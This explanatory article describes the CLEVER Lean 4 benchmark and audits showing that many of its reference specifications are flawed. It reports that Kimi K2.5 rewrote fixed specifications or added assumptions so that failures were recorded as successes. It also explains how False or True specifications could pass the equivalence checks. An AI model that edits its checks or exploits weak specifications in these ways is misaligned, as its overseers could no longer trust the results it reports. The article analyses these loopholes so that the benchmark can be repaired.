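# CLEVER: a Lean 4 benchmark for end-to-end formally verified code generation

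## What does CLEVER ask a model to do, and how is the result scored?

CLEVER, short for Curated Lean Verified Code Generation Benchmark, is a set of 161 small programming tasks that test whether an AI model can write a program and prove it correct. In each task, the model gets a short English description and must use it to write a formal statement of what the program must do, the program itself, and two mathematical proofs, which a computer then checks. Amitayush Thakur, Swarat Chaudhuri and seven co-authors at the University of Texas at Austin, Amazon and Caltech released the benchmark in May 2025. The paper, *CLEVER* by Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

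### What a proof adds to testing

Programmers mostly check code by running it on examples. A test suite for a sorting function might contain twenty lists, and the function could pass on all twenty and still fail on another. A proof covers every possible input, but only relative to a specification, an exact statement of what counts as correct behaviour. A specification often has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which its output has to meet.

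Writing a correct specification is harder than it looks. On their conference poster, Thakur and colleagues give the example of sorting, where for any two positions i < j in the list, the element at i must be no larger than the element at j. But the printed Lean code applies this condition to the input list instead of the sorted one, so no sorting function could satisfy it on an unsorted input. Even with that error fixed, a function that replaced every element with zero would pass, because the condition doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input. A proof that a program meets a bad specification is worth little, so CLEVER tests the writing of specifications as well as programs.

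The benchmark uses Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Every expression in Lean has a type. The number −3 has type `Int`, and a statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 has type `Prop`, the type of propositions. False statements also have type `Prop`, but they have no proof. A proof is an expression whose type is the proposition it proves, so Lean checks a proof by checking its type. Most proofs consist of tactics, short commands such as `simp` (simplify) from which Lean builds the full expression.

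A specification in CLEVER is a function that takes a program and an input and returns a `Prop`, or proposition. Unlike a `Bool`, a truth value that a program can compute, a `Prop` can range over infinitely many numbers, and Lean may have no procedure for deciding whether it is true.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a proof or definition that the author has not yet supplied. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, with warnings, so any scoring system built on Lean has to check for the word and reject submissions that contain it.

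### From HumanEval to a Lean file

The tasks come from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises that OpenAI researchers published in 2021. Thakur and colleagues adapted 161 of them. They left out problem 162, which asks for an MD5 checksum (a short fingerprint of a text), because they found no popular hashing library for Lean. It is also hard to specify MD5 without spelling out the computation itself. The other two omitted problems, 22 and 137, depend on Python's dynamic types, which let the same variable hold a number on one call and a string on the next, while Lean fixes every type in advance.

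CLEVER keeps the milder cases. A Python function that returns either a binary string or nothing has the result type `Option String` in Lean, and one that returns either a list of words or a number has the type `(List String) ⊕ Nat`. In the entries on Hugging Face's *CLEVER* page, exact fractions (`Rat`) replace Python's floating-point numbers, so the proofs need no reasoning about rounding. The annotators took an average of 25 minutes to write a specification and another 15 minutes to review a colleague's.

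Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), who audited the benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, list six parts of a task file:

1. the English description, as a comment, with the function's signature and example uses;
2. the header of `generated_spec`, the specification that the model will write, with `sorry` for a body;
3. `problem_spec`, the reference specification, which a human annotator wrote;
4. a theorem stating that the two specifications are equivalent, with `sorry` for a proof;
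5. the header of `implementation`, the program, again with `sorry` for a body;
6. a theorem stating that the program satisfies `problem_spec`, with `sorry` for a proof.

The files also contain some formal test cases and any helper definitions the problem needs. Only 43 of the 161 files include a reference program in Lean, and only 4 include a finished correctness proof. None includes an equivalence proof, so a model could not have memorised one from the benchmark.

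### The four steps and the two theorems

The first stage, specification certification, has two steps. The model reads the English and writes `generated_spec` without seeing the reference. Once it has done so, it does get to see the reference, and it has to prove that the two specifications agree. With P for the reference specification and Q for the model's, the theorem has this form:

∀ f, (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x)

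This means that any function of the right type meets the reference on all inputs exactly when it meets the model's specification on all inputs, so the same programs pass both specifications. Both papers call this an isomorphism.

The placement of the quantifiers is useful and probably deliberate. A simpler theorem that compared the specifications at each input separately (∀ f x, P f x ↔ Q f x) would fail for some equivalent pairs, because several references constrain the output on one input by the output on another. For example, the sample problem in the prompts of Thakur and colleagues asks for the absolute value of an integer, and its reference requires, among other things, that the program return the same value for −x as for x. The model's specification in the sample requires the program to return x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise. Suppose a broken program returns 3 for the input 3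 and 7 for the input −3. At the input 3 alone, it satisfies the model's specification but violates the reference. Over all inputs it fails both, and the equivalence theorem holds.

The second stage is implementation certification. The model writes the program and then proves:

∀ x, problem_spec implementation x

The target here is the reference specification, even though the model has just written its own. Thakur and colleagues wanted to measure program-writing separately from specification-writing, so that a model that misreads the English in the first step can still earn credit for a correct program in the fourth. This does not disadvantage a model that has passed the second step, because the equivalence theorem can be used to convert a correctness proof for one specification into a proof for the other.

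### Problem 53 from start to finish

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. The English reads "Add two numbers x and y", and the examples are 2 and 3, giving 5, and 5 and 7, giving 12. The reference specification, with new comments, is:

```lean
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) :=
  -- the condition that a result has to meet
  let spec (res : Int) := res - x - y = 0
  -- the program returns a result, and that result meets the condition
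  ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ spec result
```

The annotators wrote the condition with subtraction so that a model could not copy the program from it. In the stored entry, a comment labels the last line as the requirement that the program terminate. Lean already rejects an ordinary function definition unless it can establish that the function terminates, so in practice the line only applies the condition to the program's output.

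**Step 1.** From the English alone, the model writes a more direct specification:

```lean
def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  -- the model supplies only this line
  impl x y = x + y
```

**Step 2.** The model has to prove the equivalence theorem, which for this task reads:

```lean
theorem spec_isomorphism :
  ∀ impl, (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔   -- the reference
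          (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y)   -- the model's version
```

The proof is about fifteen lines long and handles the two directions of the ↔ separately. The left-to-right direction starts with impl x y − x − y = 0 and uses `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, to reach impl x y = x + y. The right-to-left direction expands the definitions and finishes with `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities.

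**Step 3.** The program is one line, `def implementation (x y : Int) : Int := x + y`.

**Step 4.** The correctness proof is shorter than the equivalence proof:

```lean
theorem correctness (x y : Int) :
    problem_spec implementation x y := by
  unfold problem_spec      -- replace the name by its definition
  let result := implementation x y
  use result               -- offer this value as the required result
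  simp [result]
  simp [implementation]    -- x + y - x - y = 0 simplifies to true
```

Lean accepts both proofs, so the task counts as solved. The task looks easy, but it was the only one any model completed end to end in the 2025 evaluation.

### Scoring against the clock

CLEVER's metric, pass@k-seconds, is the share of tasks that a system solves within k seconds, with k set to 600. Many code benchmarks limit attempts instead; pass@10, for instance, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of ten tries. Thakur and colleagues use a time limit to compare approaches that differ in model size, speed and use of paid services. In their pseudocode, the four steps share the 600 seconds. At each step, the system calls the model until the output compiles, then moves on with the remaining time.

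In this loop, a specification passes the first step as soon as it compiles, even if it is wrong, and the pseudocode has no way to return to that step. A model that misreads the task in the first minute can therefore spend the other nine trying to prove a false equivalence. Errors in programs are somewhat more likely to be caught, because a program counts as compiling only if it also passes example tests adapted from HumanEval.

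A task counts towards the main score, end-to-end success, only if Lean accepts both the equivalence proof and the correctness proof. Thakur and colleagues report compilation rates separately, as a sign of how fluently a model writes Lean. They exclude the test cases from the main score because tests cover only some inputs.

CLEVER also reports how often each stage succeeds by itself. As written, the pseudocode never reaches the program stage on a task where the equivalence proof has failed. But one configuration certified 14 programs and only 2 specifications, so the evaluation must also have run the second stage on tasks that failed the first.

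### Which specification does the program-writer see?

The correctness proof is always about the reference specification, but it is less clear which specification the model sees while writing the program. In Thakur and colleagues' pseudocode, the program-writing step receives the English description and the model's own specification. The prompts printed in the same paper instead supply the reference specification, `problem_spec`, along with the English description and the test cases. Thakur (2025), announcing *CLEVER* on the Lean community's Zulip chat, described the second stage as starting from "the verified specification", which could mean either one.

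Sosso and colleagues take CLEVER's protocol to use the reference specification, and in their main run the models write programs from it. That is probably the better reading because it matches the prompts and fits the aim of scoring the two stages independently. The scores would not be independent if a bad specification from the first step misled the model in the third.

If a model has already proved its specification equivalent to the reference, the choice between them affects the difficulty of the second stage more than its meaning. In problem 53, the model's own specification, impl x y = x + y, states the program directly, while the reference requires rearranging an equation to find it. If the model failed the first stage, the choice can determine whether it can pass the second.

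### Submitting a solution

Anyone can run the benchmark with the Python package `clever_bench`, documented on PyPI's *CLEVER* page. After installing the package, Linux users run `clever-bench-install`, which works without an existing copy of Lean. Users on other systems install Lean 4 and build the project by hand. The user then loads either the HumanEval tasks or a small sample set and picks a component of the pipeline, such as proof generation. The package returns each problem without the fields irrelevant to that component. For example, a model writing a specification gets the natural-language description but not the reference specification.

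The user fills in the missing fields as text (for proof generation, `implementation` and `correctness_proof`) and calls `submit_async`. The package assembles a Lean script from the pieces, compiles it and checks that no `sorry` remains. It returns a `ValidationResult` with a verdict and any error message from Lean.

The documented example allows 30 seconds for this check. This is separate from the original experiment's 600-second limit on the model's own work, which later users can change. Sosso and colleagues, using a lightly edited version of the evaluation scripts, gave two of their three systems one hour per attempt and the third four hours.

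## How does CLEVER guard against trivial specifications, and do the guards hold?

A model can exploit a specification that is too weak by writing a trivial program that meets it. It can also copy the program from a specification that spells out the computation. Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER to prevent both, and they give an example of each.

### Weak specifications and leaky ones

The weak specification comes from FVAPPS, a set of 4,715 Lean programming problems that Quinn Dougherty and Ronak Mehta published in 2025. A language model wrote the specifications. In one problem, a candidate wants the vote of everyone in a group. The candidate can pay a voter to join, or wait until enough others have joined for that voter to join for free. The program has to find the lowest total cost. In the problem's example, one of the five voters joins for free only after five others have joined, but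 there are only four others, so the candidate has to pay that voter.

FVAPPS requires proofs of four properties for this task. The cost must be at least 0, which is true of every natural number, and at most the sum of all the prices. It must also be 0 when every voter joins for free from the start, and in one specific case of the same kind. A program that always returns 0 has all four properties, so the proofs can't rule it out. Tests could catch such a program, and FVAPPS includes test cases for 1,083 of its problems.

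Thakur and colleagues call a specification leaky if it gives away the program. Their example is the nth Fibonacci number. A leaky specification of it, with one variable renamed, contains these lines:

```lean
match n with
| 0     => result = 0
| 1     => result = 1
| k + 2 => result = implementation k + implementation (k + 1)
```

To get a working program, a model only has to delete `result =` from each line. The alternative is an inductive relation, a set of rules for which pairs of numbers belong together. With shorter names, it is:

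```lean
inductive Fib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : Fib 0 0
  | one  : Fib 1 1
  | step : ∀ n a b, Fib n a → Fib (n + 1) b → Fib (n + 2) (a + b)
```

The specification then requires `Fib n result`. Lean can't run this relation to get a result from n, so a model can't paste it in as a program, but it can still read the recurrence in the `step` rule. The relation changes the proof more, because the model now has to argue by induction on n. In the leaky version, a recursive program matches the specification line by line, so the proof can mostly unfold definitions.

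The appendix to the same paper has another supposedly leaky Fibonacci specification that is also weak. It joins three conditions with "or": if n = 0, the result is 0; if n = 1, the result is 1; if n is at least 2, the result is the last entry of a suitable array. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true. Since n can't be both 0 and 1, at least one of the first two conditions is always true, so every program meets the specification. The specification should have joined the conditions with "and". Sosso and colleagues report the same mistake in the released reference for problem 161.

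### What each guard blocks

CLEVER's main guard against weak specifications is requiring the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to the reference. Suppose a model writes `True` as its specification, which every program meets. It then has to prove that every program also meets the reference, which is impossible if any program fails the reference. The model sees the reference only after writing its own specification, so it can't copy the reference.

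The correctness proof gives further protection because it must show that the program meets the reference specification. If models could choose the specification, they could write a weak one and a trivial program to meet it. This guard works only if the reference stays fixed, and an agent that can edit the whole file can change it. In early runs of the audit, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, sometimes rewrote a fixed specification or added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes, so Sosso and colleagues added a check that restores the original text.

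To prevent copying, Thakur and colleagues use what they call non-computable specifications, meaning propositions that Lean can't settle by computation alone. This differs from Lean's keyword `noncomputable`, which marks a definition that Lean can't compile into runnable code. They apply their definition loosely. In problem 53, once the inputs and the program's output are known, the reference specification reduces to whether a certain integer is 0, which Lean can easily compute. In practice, the label seems to mean that a specification doesn't read like a program.

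Some released reference specifications do read like implementations. Problem 66 asks for the sum of the character codes of the capital letters in a string. For strings of more than one character, its reference requires the result to equal the first character's contribution plus the program's own output on the rest of the string, the same pattern as in the leaky Fibonacci specification. Problem 83 asks how many n-digit numbers start or end with 1. Its reference gives the answer as the size of a set, which the annotator hoped would force models to find a formula, but according to a note in the task description, a program could just go through the numbers and count.

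All of these guards assume that the reference is right, and only people check it. The annotators reviewed each other's references, some of which were complex and took over an hour to write. For a small random sample, they also wrote correctness proofs, ranging from 10 lines for problem 17 to 225 lines for problem 0. A correctness proof shows that the right program meets the reference, but this is also true of a reference that is too weak. Detecting a weak reference requires checking whether a wrong program meets it too.

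### Problem 72

Thakur and colleagues present problem 72 as their main illustration of non-computable specifications. The program receives a list of integers q and a number w, and must return true if and only if q is a palindrome and its sum is at most w. They compare two specifications:

```lean
-- the "leaky" version
result ↔ (List.Palindrome q ∧ List.sum q ≤ w)

-- the "non-computable" version
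(result → List.Palindrome q) ∧
(result → List.sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ List.Palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved the leaky version by copying the right-hand side as its program and proving it correct with a few simplification steps. For the non-computable version, it wrote a program that compared the list with its reverse, but its proof failed to compile. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that the non-computable version forces a model to reason.

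But the non-computable version is incomplete. The third line, "if not a palindrome, then not true", is the contrapositive of the first, "if true, then a palindrome", so it adds no new requirement, and the fourth repeats the second in the same way. The four lines require that the program never return true wrongly, but not that it return true when both conditions hold. A program that returns false on every input therefore meets the specification, and the proof is easy because each line then has either a false premise or a true conclusion.

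The four lines don't hide much either. Both conditions appear in them word for word, and the annotators' own program in the released entry joins the two with "and", just as GPT-4o did. They are also no harder for Lean to compute than the leaky version, since they combine the same two facts with "if" and "not". Adding the missing requirement, that the result be true when both conditions hold, would make them logically equivalent to the leaky version, as any complete specification of this task must be. An annotator can therefore only disguise the logic, and in this case doing so left out half of the meaning. This is worse than leaking the logic, because a program copied from a complete specification is at least correct, while a program that never returns true can be proved to satisfy this incomplete one.

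The flaw is in the released benchmark as well as the paper. Sosso and colleagues list problem 72 among the 80 references they consider erroneous, with the comment that "false always satisfies". Problem 72 is also one of the four entries that come with a finished correctness proof, which is about a dozen lines long and did not expose the flaw.

Several other references have weaknesses like the one in the FVAPPS election task. According to Sosso and colleagues, an empty output meets the references for problems 7, 51 and 111, and a program that always answers "YES" meets the one for problem 110. Problem 69 asks for the largest number in a list of positive integers that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. The reference requires the result to differ from −1 exactly when some number in the list equals the result and has the right properties. A program that always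 returns −1 meets this requirement because both halves of the condition are then false.

CLEVER's example tests would catch many of these programs, but in a published copy of the dataset, all six Lean tests for problem 72 are commented out.

The equivalence proof also makes it harder to exploit problem 72 end to end, because a model would have to leave out the same requirement from its own specification before seeing the reference. But the same guard penalises models that get the specification right. A complete specification rejects the always-false program, which the reference accepts, so the two aren't equivalent and the model fails the first stage.

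Some evidence suggests that weak references help models earn credit in the second stage. Sosso and colleagues identified 17 flawed entries where the type of error suggested that the reference was too weak. Their agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, proved a program correct on 13 of them, compared with 21 of the other 64 flawed entries. The analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't show that the agent was cheating. A correct program also meets a weak reference, so the agent's programs may well have been sensible.

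### Two impossible specifications count as equivalent

The equivalence theorem also has a gap, because it can hold for two unrelated specifications. It requires (∀ x, P f x) ↔ (∀ x, Q f x) for every program f, where P is the reference specification and Q is the model's. If no program can meet P on all inputs and none can meet Q on all inputs, both sides are false for every f, so the equivalence is true.

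A single input with no acceptable result makes a specification impossible to satisfy. Problem 67 gives the program a text such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits in a basket, and asks for the number of mangoes. The reference specification requires two numbers a and b such that the text reads "a apples and b oranges" and a + b equals the total minus the result. But the text can be any string, and for "hello" no such numbers exist, so no result is acceptable. The annotators should have made the format of the text a precondition.

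A model could therefore write `False` as its specification for problem 67 and prove it equivalent to the reference, since no program meets `False` and none meets the reference on "hello".

Sosso and colleagues found two such vacuous equivalences among the proofs Lean accepted, on problems 67 and 160. Both came from a run in which the Claude agent wrote up to four candidate specifications per task. In other runs, the same agent had reported that the reference specification for problem 67 was faulty. In problem 160, the task is to evaluate an arithmetic expression, but a fixed helper definition in the task file gives no value for division by zero, so no program can meet the reference on an expression such as 1 // 0.

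In their summaries of the flawed reference specifications, Sosso and colleagues describe thirteen as unsatisfiable, including the one for problem 67. If those descriptions are right, a model that answered `False` to every task could pass specification certification on all thirteen, provided it found the proofs. The best configuration in the 2025 evaluation passed certification on three tasks.

CLEVER's main score is safe from this particular trick, because no program can pass the second stage if the reference is impossible.

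### Would the proposed repairs work?

Sosso and colleagues suggest two ways to close the gap. CLEVER could use a pointwise theorem, which compares the specifications at each input separately. Or it could require a witness for each specification, meaning a program with a proof that it meets the specification on all inputs.

A pointwise theorem would stop the `False` trick on problem 67. For the text "5 apples and 6 oranges" and a total of 19, a program that returns 8 satisfies the reference specification but not `False`, so the two specifications disagree on that input. The theorem wouldn't rule out every impossible specification, because two copies of the same impossible specification agree at every input.

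A pointwise theorem would also reject some correct specifications, as in the absolute-value task from CLEVER's sample prompts, where the reference compares the program's outputs on x and −x. The same problem arises in CLEVER's released tasks. Problem 8 asks for the sum and product of a list. Its reference requires, among other things, that the program's sum for the whole list minus its sum for the list without the first element equal that first element. Suppose a program returns the correct sum (3) and product for [1, 2] but wrongly returns 5 as the sum for [2]. On [1, 2], the program meets a direct specification but fails the reference, because 3 − 5 isn't 1. The audit found no fault with this reference, but under a pointwise theorem, a model's specification that simply required the correct sum and product would fail.

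The witness is the better repair because it guarantees that the specifications can be met and doesn't reject any correct pair that a program can meet. If the equivalence theorem holds, a program that meets the reference also meets the model's specification, so one witness is enough.

If the reference and the model's specification both depend only on the output for the current input, a witness makes the existing theorem as strong as the pointwise one. Changing a witness's output at one input to any other value the reference allows there gives a program that still meets the reference everywhere. By the equivalence theorem, that program also meets the model's specification everywhere, including at the changed input. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two specifications allow the same outputs at every input.

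The drawback is that someone has to find a witness, which amounts to solving the second stage of the task. Sosso and colleagues say that a correctness proof would depend on an open problem about prime Fibonacci numbers for problem 39 and on the Collatz conjecture for problem 123. For most tasks, though, the maintainers could supply a witness once and keep it private. The audit's three agents together proved programs correct against 109 of the 161 references, and each of those programs is a witness.

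### A specification that every program meets

Neither repair deals with the opposite kind of vacuous equivalence, where every program meets both specifications. Problem 85 asks for the sum of the even elements at odd positions in a list. The reference is meant to contain one condition for empty lists and another for non-empty ones, but the annotators left out the parentheses between them. Lean groups "and" more tightly than "if … then", so it reads the condition as:

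```lean
lst.length = 0 →
  ((result = 0 ∧ lst.length > 0) → ...)  -- the intended sum goes here
```

The condition is true for every list, because the first premise is false when the list is non-empty and the second, that the length is greater than 0, is false when it is empty. The requirement on the sum therefore never applies, and every program satisfies the reference specification.

A model could therefore write `True` as its specification, prove it equivalent to the reference, and submit a program that returns 2 for every list. The program would pass the released entry's only test, [4, 2, 6, 7], whose answer is 2, and the submission would count as an end-to-end success. A pointwise theorem wouldn't prevent this, because the two specifications agree on every input, and neither would a witness, because any program can serve as one. No run in the audit is reported to have tried this, and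 a model would have to write `True` without having seen the reference. But a model that ignored the English description could try it on every task.

Catching this flaw requires checking that the reference rejects a program known to be wrong. Not every wrong program reveals the flaw. On problem 72, the reference correctly rejects a program that always returns true but accepts one that always returns false. Sosso and colleagues recommend checking references while people are still writing them, using an AI reviewer and property-based testing, which tries a specification on many generated inputs. Even testing a short list of constant outputs, such as false, −1, "YES" and the empty string, would have exposed the flaw in problems 51, 69, 72 and 110.

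## How reliable are CLEVER's reference specifications?

About half of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications contain errors, and Thakur and colleagues, who built the benchmark, have accepted this finding. They had presented the references as complete and free of loopholes. Two research groups checked that claim in 2026, one with automated tests and the other by having AI agents work through every task.

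### Testing with altered answers

Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026) published the quicker check in April, in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*. They ran property-based tests built around CLEVER's stored examples, which each pair an input with the right output. They checked, for each example, that the input met any precondition, that the right output satisfied the reference, and that no other output did. To look for other outputs, their software generated random values and slightly altered the right output, for instance by flipping a truth value, slightly changing a number or deleting an element from a list. If an altered output still satisfied the reference, the reference was probably missing a requirement.

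They reported 18 of the 161 entries (11.2%) as defective. In 16 the reference specification was too weak, in one it was possibly wrong, and in one a reference program was faulty. The tests needed no AI and took less than a day on a laptop. The CLEVER team acknowledged all 18 problems.

This method depends heavily on the stored tests. If a reference specification is impossible to satisfy on an unusual input, tests with ordinary inputs won't reveal it. The group missed the flaw in problem 72, probably because that task's tests are commented out. The method also assumes that each input has only one correct output, so it raises false alarms on tasks with several correct outputs.

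### An audit by three coding agents

Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on all 161 tasks. For each task, an agent wrote a specification from the English description, and a fresh copy of the agent then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. An agent that failed had to say why. It could report that it had not found a proof, that one of the specifications contradicted the description or the tests, or that both specifications were defensible readings. It had to support either of the last two verdicts with an argument, typically a concrete counterexample. The agents also wrote programs and tried to prove them correct, which gave them another chance to report faults.

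The published verdicts come from Claude's attempts at the specification stage under three different prompts. A task counted as flawed if Claude flagged the reference as faulty in any run. This is a low threshold, but Claude flagged the benchmark as faulty in at least two runs for 73 of the 81 tasks in question, which are the 80 with flawed references and problem 160, where the fault is in a helper definition.

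In 13 other tasks, the reference is sound but the English allows another reading. Sosso and colleagues also list four tasks (32, 39, 123 and 160) that no model can complete because of parts it isn't allowed to change. These groups overlap slightly and together cover 95 tasks, leaving 66 with no reported problem.

Going by the task numbers, 14 of the 18 entries that Feng and colleagues reported are among the 80. Two more, problems 29 and 30, are among the 13 with a second reading. The other two are problem 9, where the complaint was about the program, and problem 96, which is sound according to the audit.

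One reason to trust the audit is that anyone can check its counterexamples by hand, whichever model found them. Another is that GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts weren't used in the count, mostly agreed with it. Together they flagged the reference as at fault in 77 of the 81 flawed tasks and in only 8 of the other 80, 5 of which had a second reading. Their agreement isn't fully independent, since all three agents used the same prompts and Lean tools.

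Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised a reference would tend to reproduce its errors. As a further control, Sosso and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, whose training data predates CLEVER, on 16 randomly chosen tasks. It flagged the reference as faulty in 7 of the 9 tasks with flawed references and in none of the other 7.

The best evidence for the findings is that CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every one, even though the findings reflect badly on their own work. According to Sosso and colleagues, the corrections are going into the next release. The maintainers had already patched some errors after a smaller trial by the same group found 17 faulty entries among 49. The full set of corrections had apparently not come out by September 2026, since a run that month in *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still used the faulty reference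 for problem 45.

### How the references go wrong

Sosso and colleagues had Claude sort the errors into twelve types. In 48 of the 80 references, the error involves a known pitfall of writing specifications in Lean, so the annotators may well have understood the task but made a mistake when formalising it.

In 15 references, the annotator confused "and" (∧) with "if … then" (→). Problem 152 gives two lists of equal length, the scores of some matches and someone's guesses, and asks how far off each guess was. In outline, the reference should have the first form below but has the second:

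```lean
scores.length = guesses.length → ...  -- if the lengths match, then ...
scores.length = guesses.length ∧ ...  -- the lengths match, and ...
```

With ∧, the specification is false for any two lists of different lengths, so no program can meet it. The opposite mistake makes the reference for Problem 84 too weak. The problem asks for the sum of a number's digits, written in binary. The reference applies its other requirements only if the output uses binary characters, but it doesn't require the output to use them, so a program can avoid the other requirements by returning "x".

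Missing parentheses spoil another 12 references, including the one for problem 85. Problem 45 asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h, and Nair and colleagues print its reference, which contains this condition:

```lean
a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → (2 * result) / a = h)
```

The annotator meant to write two separate rules, one for a = 0 and one for every other base. Without parentheses around the first rule, Lean applies a = 0 as a condition on the whole line. So for a triangle with base 2 and height 3, the reference accepts 999 as well as the right answer, 3. A program that returned 0 for every triangle would also pass.

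Four references go wrong because Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers or fractions. In problems 36, 109 and 153, a subtraction that should give a negative number gives 0 instead. In problem 139, Lean drops the remainder of a division. The task is to compute the "Brazilian factorial" of n, the product n! × (n−1)! × … × 1!. Its reference requires the result to be 1 for n = 0, and for larger n it requires:

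result / n! = impl(n − 1)

For n = 1, this correctly gives 1. For n = 2, the result divided by 2 must be 1, and both 2 and 3 pass because Lean rounds 3/2 down to 1. The error then grows. A program that returns 3 for n = 2 can return anything from 18 to 23 for n = 3, where the right answer is 12. Writing the rule as a multiplication, result = n! × impl(n − 1), would have allowed only the right answers.

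Thakur and colleagues present a 35-line correctness proof for this task as an example of a model's success. Claude 3.7 found the proof with COPRA, an agent that searches for proofs step by step. The proof is valid, but like the one stored for problem 72, it did not expose the flaw.

Lean's default values cause similar trouble. One common notation for the first character of a string returns the letter A, whose character code is 65, when the string is empty. The reference for problem 66, which is to sum the codes of a string's capital letters, therefore requires 0 to equal 65 for the empty string.

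The largest group consists of 21 references that describe the wrong task. In Problem 94, the task is to find the digit sum of the largest prime in a list, but the reference uses the smallest prime because an inequality is reversed. For the list [7, 23], the right answer is 2 + 3 = 5, but the reference requires 7. In Problem 114, the task is to find the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring elements. The annotator used Lean's `List.sublists`, which also includes selections with gaps. For [−1, 5, −2], the right answer is −2, but the reference requires −3, the sum of the two negative numbers.

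### Tasks that depend on open problems

Problem 39 asks for the nth prime number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …). A correct program must return an answer for every n, so a correctness proof would have to show that the sequence contains infinitely many primes. This was still an open question when the audit appeared. Thakur and colleagues knew about the difficulty and included the task anyway. Their sample program has a `sorry` in place of the proof that it terminates.

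The reference for problem 39 also contains an unrelated error. It identifies the nth prime Fibonacci number by requiring that there be exactly one set of n − 1 smaller prime Fibonacci numbers. For n = 1, the empty set is the only such set whatever the candidate, so the reference accepts 13 as the first prime Fibonacci number, although the correct answer is 2.

Problem 123 requires a program that lists the odd numbers in the Collatz sequence starting from n. In a Collatz sequence, each even number is followed by half its value and each odd number m by 3m + 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every such sequence reaches 1. According to Sosso and colleagues, proving a program correct for this task would essentially require proving the conjecture.

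### What the errors do to scores

A correct specification fails the first stage when the reference is wrong, so a model that specified every task correctly would still fail about half of them. By the audit's count, it could complete at most 78 of the 161 tasks end to end, and only if its specifications also happened to match the annotator's interpretation wherever the English was ambiguous.

Flawed references have a less predictable effect on the second stage. Some, like the one for problem 152, reject every program. But Claude still proved programs correct against the reference on 34 of the 81 flawed tasks, GPT-5.4 on 33 and Kimi on 24. The agents could see the reference while writing the program, so they could satisfy it even where it contradicted the English description. All three models succeeded more often where the error had weakened the reference.

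For the same reason, writing correctness proofs is a poor way to find bad references. Claude said the reference was at fault in 79 tasks when it compared specifications under the two main prompts, but in only 44 when it tried to prove programs correct.

### When two readings are both right

Repairing the references wouldn't fix everything, because English descriptions are often ambiguous. Problem 30 is to return the positive numbers in a list. For [5, −1, 3], the obvious answer is [5, 3], but the reference allows any order, so it also accepts [3, 5]. Claude's specifications required the original order. Both readings are defensible, but they aren't equivalent, so Claude failed the problem. Feng and colleagues counted the same reference as too weak.

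Many disputes concern unusual inputs. Problem 21 asks for a list to be rescaled so that its smallest number becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This is impossible for [5, 5], so whoever writes a specification has to decide what should happen in that case. Sosso and colleagues recorded 142 causes of such mismatches in Claude's runs. Of these, 73 concerned the limits of the allowed inputs and 37 the form of the output, such as its order.

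Problem 45 has this difficulty as well as its missing parentheses. In the run by Nair and colleagues, the model's specification required the correct area when the base and height were at least 0, and did not constrain the result for negative values. Even with the parentheses fixed, the reference would cover negative values too, so this sensible specification would still fail.

The natural reading of problem 32 is impossible to satisfy. The task is to find a root of a polynomial of odd degree, a value of x at which it equals zero. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root, but the program has to return a fraction, and x³ + 2 is zero only at an irrational number. The reference specification instead accepts any x at which the polynomial is within a millionth of zero. The English description never mentions approximation, so a model cannot guess that limit.

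Sosso and colleagues list problem 32 as infeasible because it lacks a precondition that a rational root exists. The problem would need that precondition if it required an exact root, but the reference accepts an approximate one, so it looks achievable. A program can get close enough by repeatedly halving an interval around the root, though no agent managed to prove such a program correct.

Guessing the annotator's reading of a task is hard even with several tries. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for up to four readings of each task it had not yet matched under the second prompt. Claude matched the reference on 9 of the 24 such tasks whose references were sound.

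The count of 80 errors is also inexact because it is sometimes unclear whether a reference is wrong or reflects an unusual reading of the problem. GPT-5.4 classified 5 of the 13 disputed references as wrong. Problem 27 is to switch the case of every letter in a string. Its reference checks only the case, not the letters themselves, so it would accept "xQQQQ" for "Hello". The audit counts this among the 80 errors but elsewhere describes it as an uncommon but defensible reading.

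### Is there a better way to score specifications?

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise CLEVER's approach in *VERINA*, which presents a rival benchmark of 189 Lean tasks. They point out that CLEVER's first stage needs a sound and complete reference specification, one that rejects every wrong program and accepts every right one. They add that developers who already had such a specification would have little use for a model that writes another.

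The audit supports the first point. The second is a less convincing criticism of a benchmark, which needs an answer key even if its users won't have one. VERINA also judges specifications against human-written references, and Feng and colleagues found faults in 16 of those references.

Ye and colleagues also object that CLEVER doesn't test the full pipeline. In VERINA's end-to-end task, the model writes its program without seeing the reference specification, then has to prove that the program meets that specification. CLEVER combines its two stages into one score, but if the model sees the reference specification before writing the program, as it did in the audit, the program is no longer based on the English description alone.

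VERINA scores a specification by first trying to prove that it agrees with the reference, and uses tests if no proof is found. In 2025, AI provers confirmed less than 4% of the specifications written by OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, while 51% of o4-mini's and 42% of Sonnet's passed the tests. Ye and colleagues inspected 20 cases that had passed the tests but had not been proved, and agreed with the test result in all of them.

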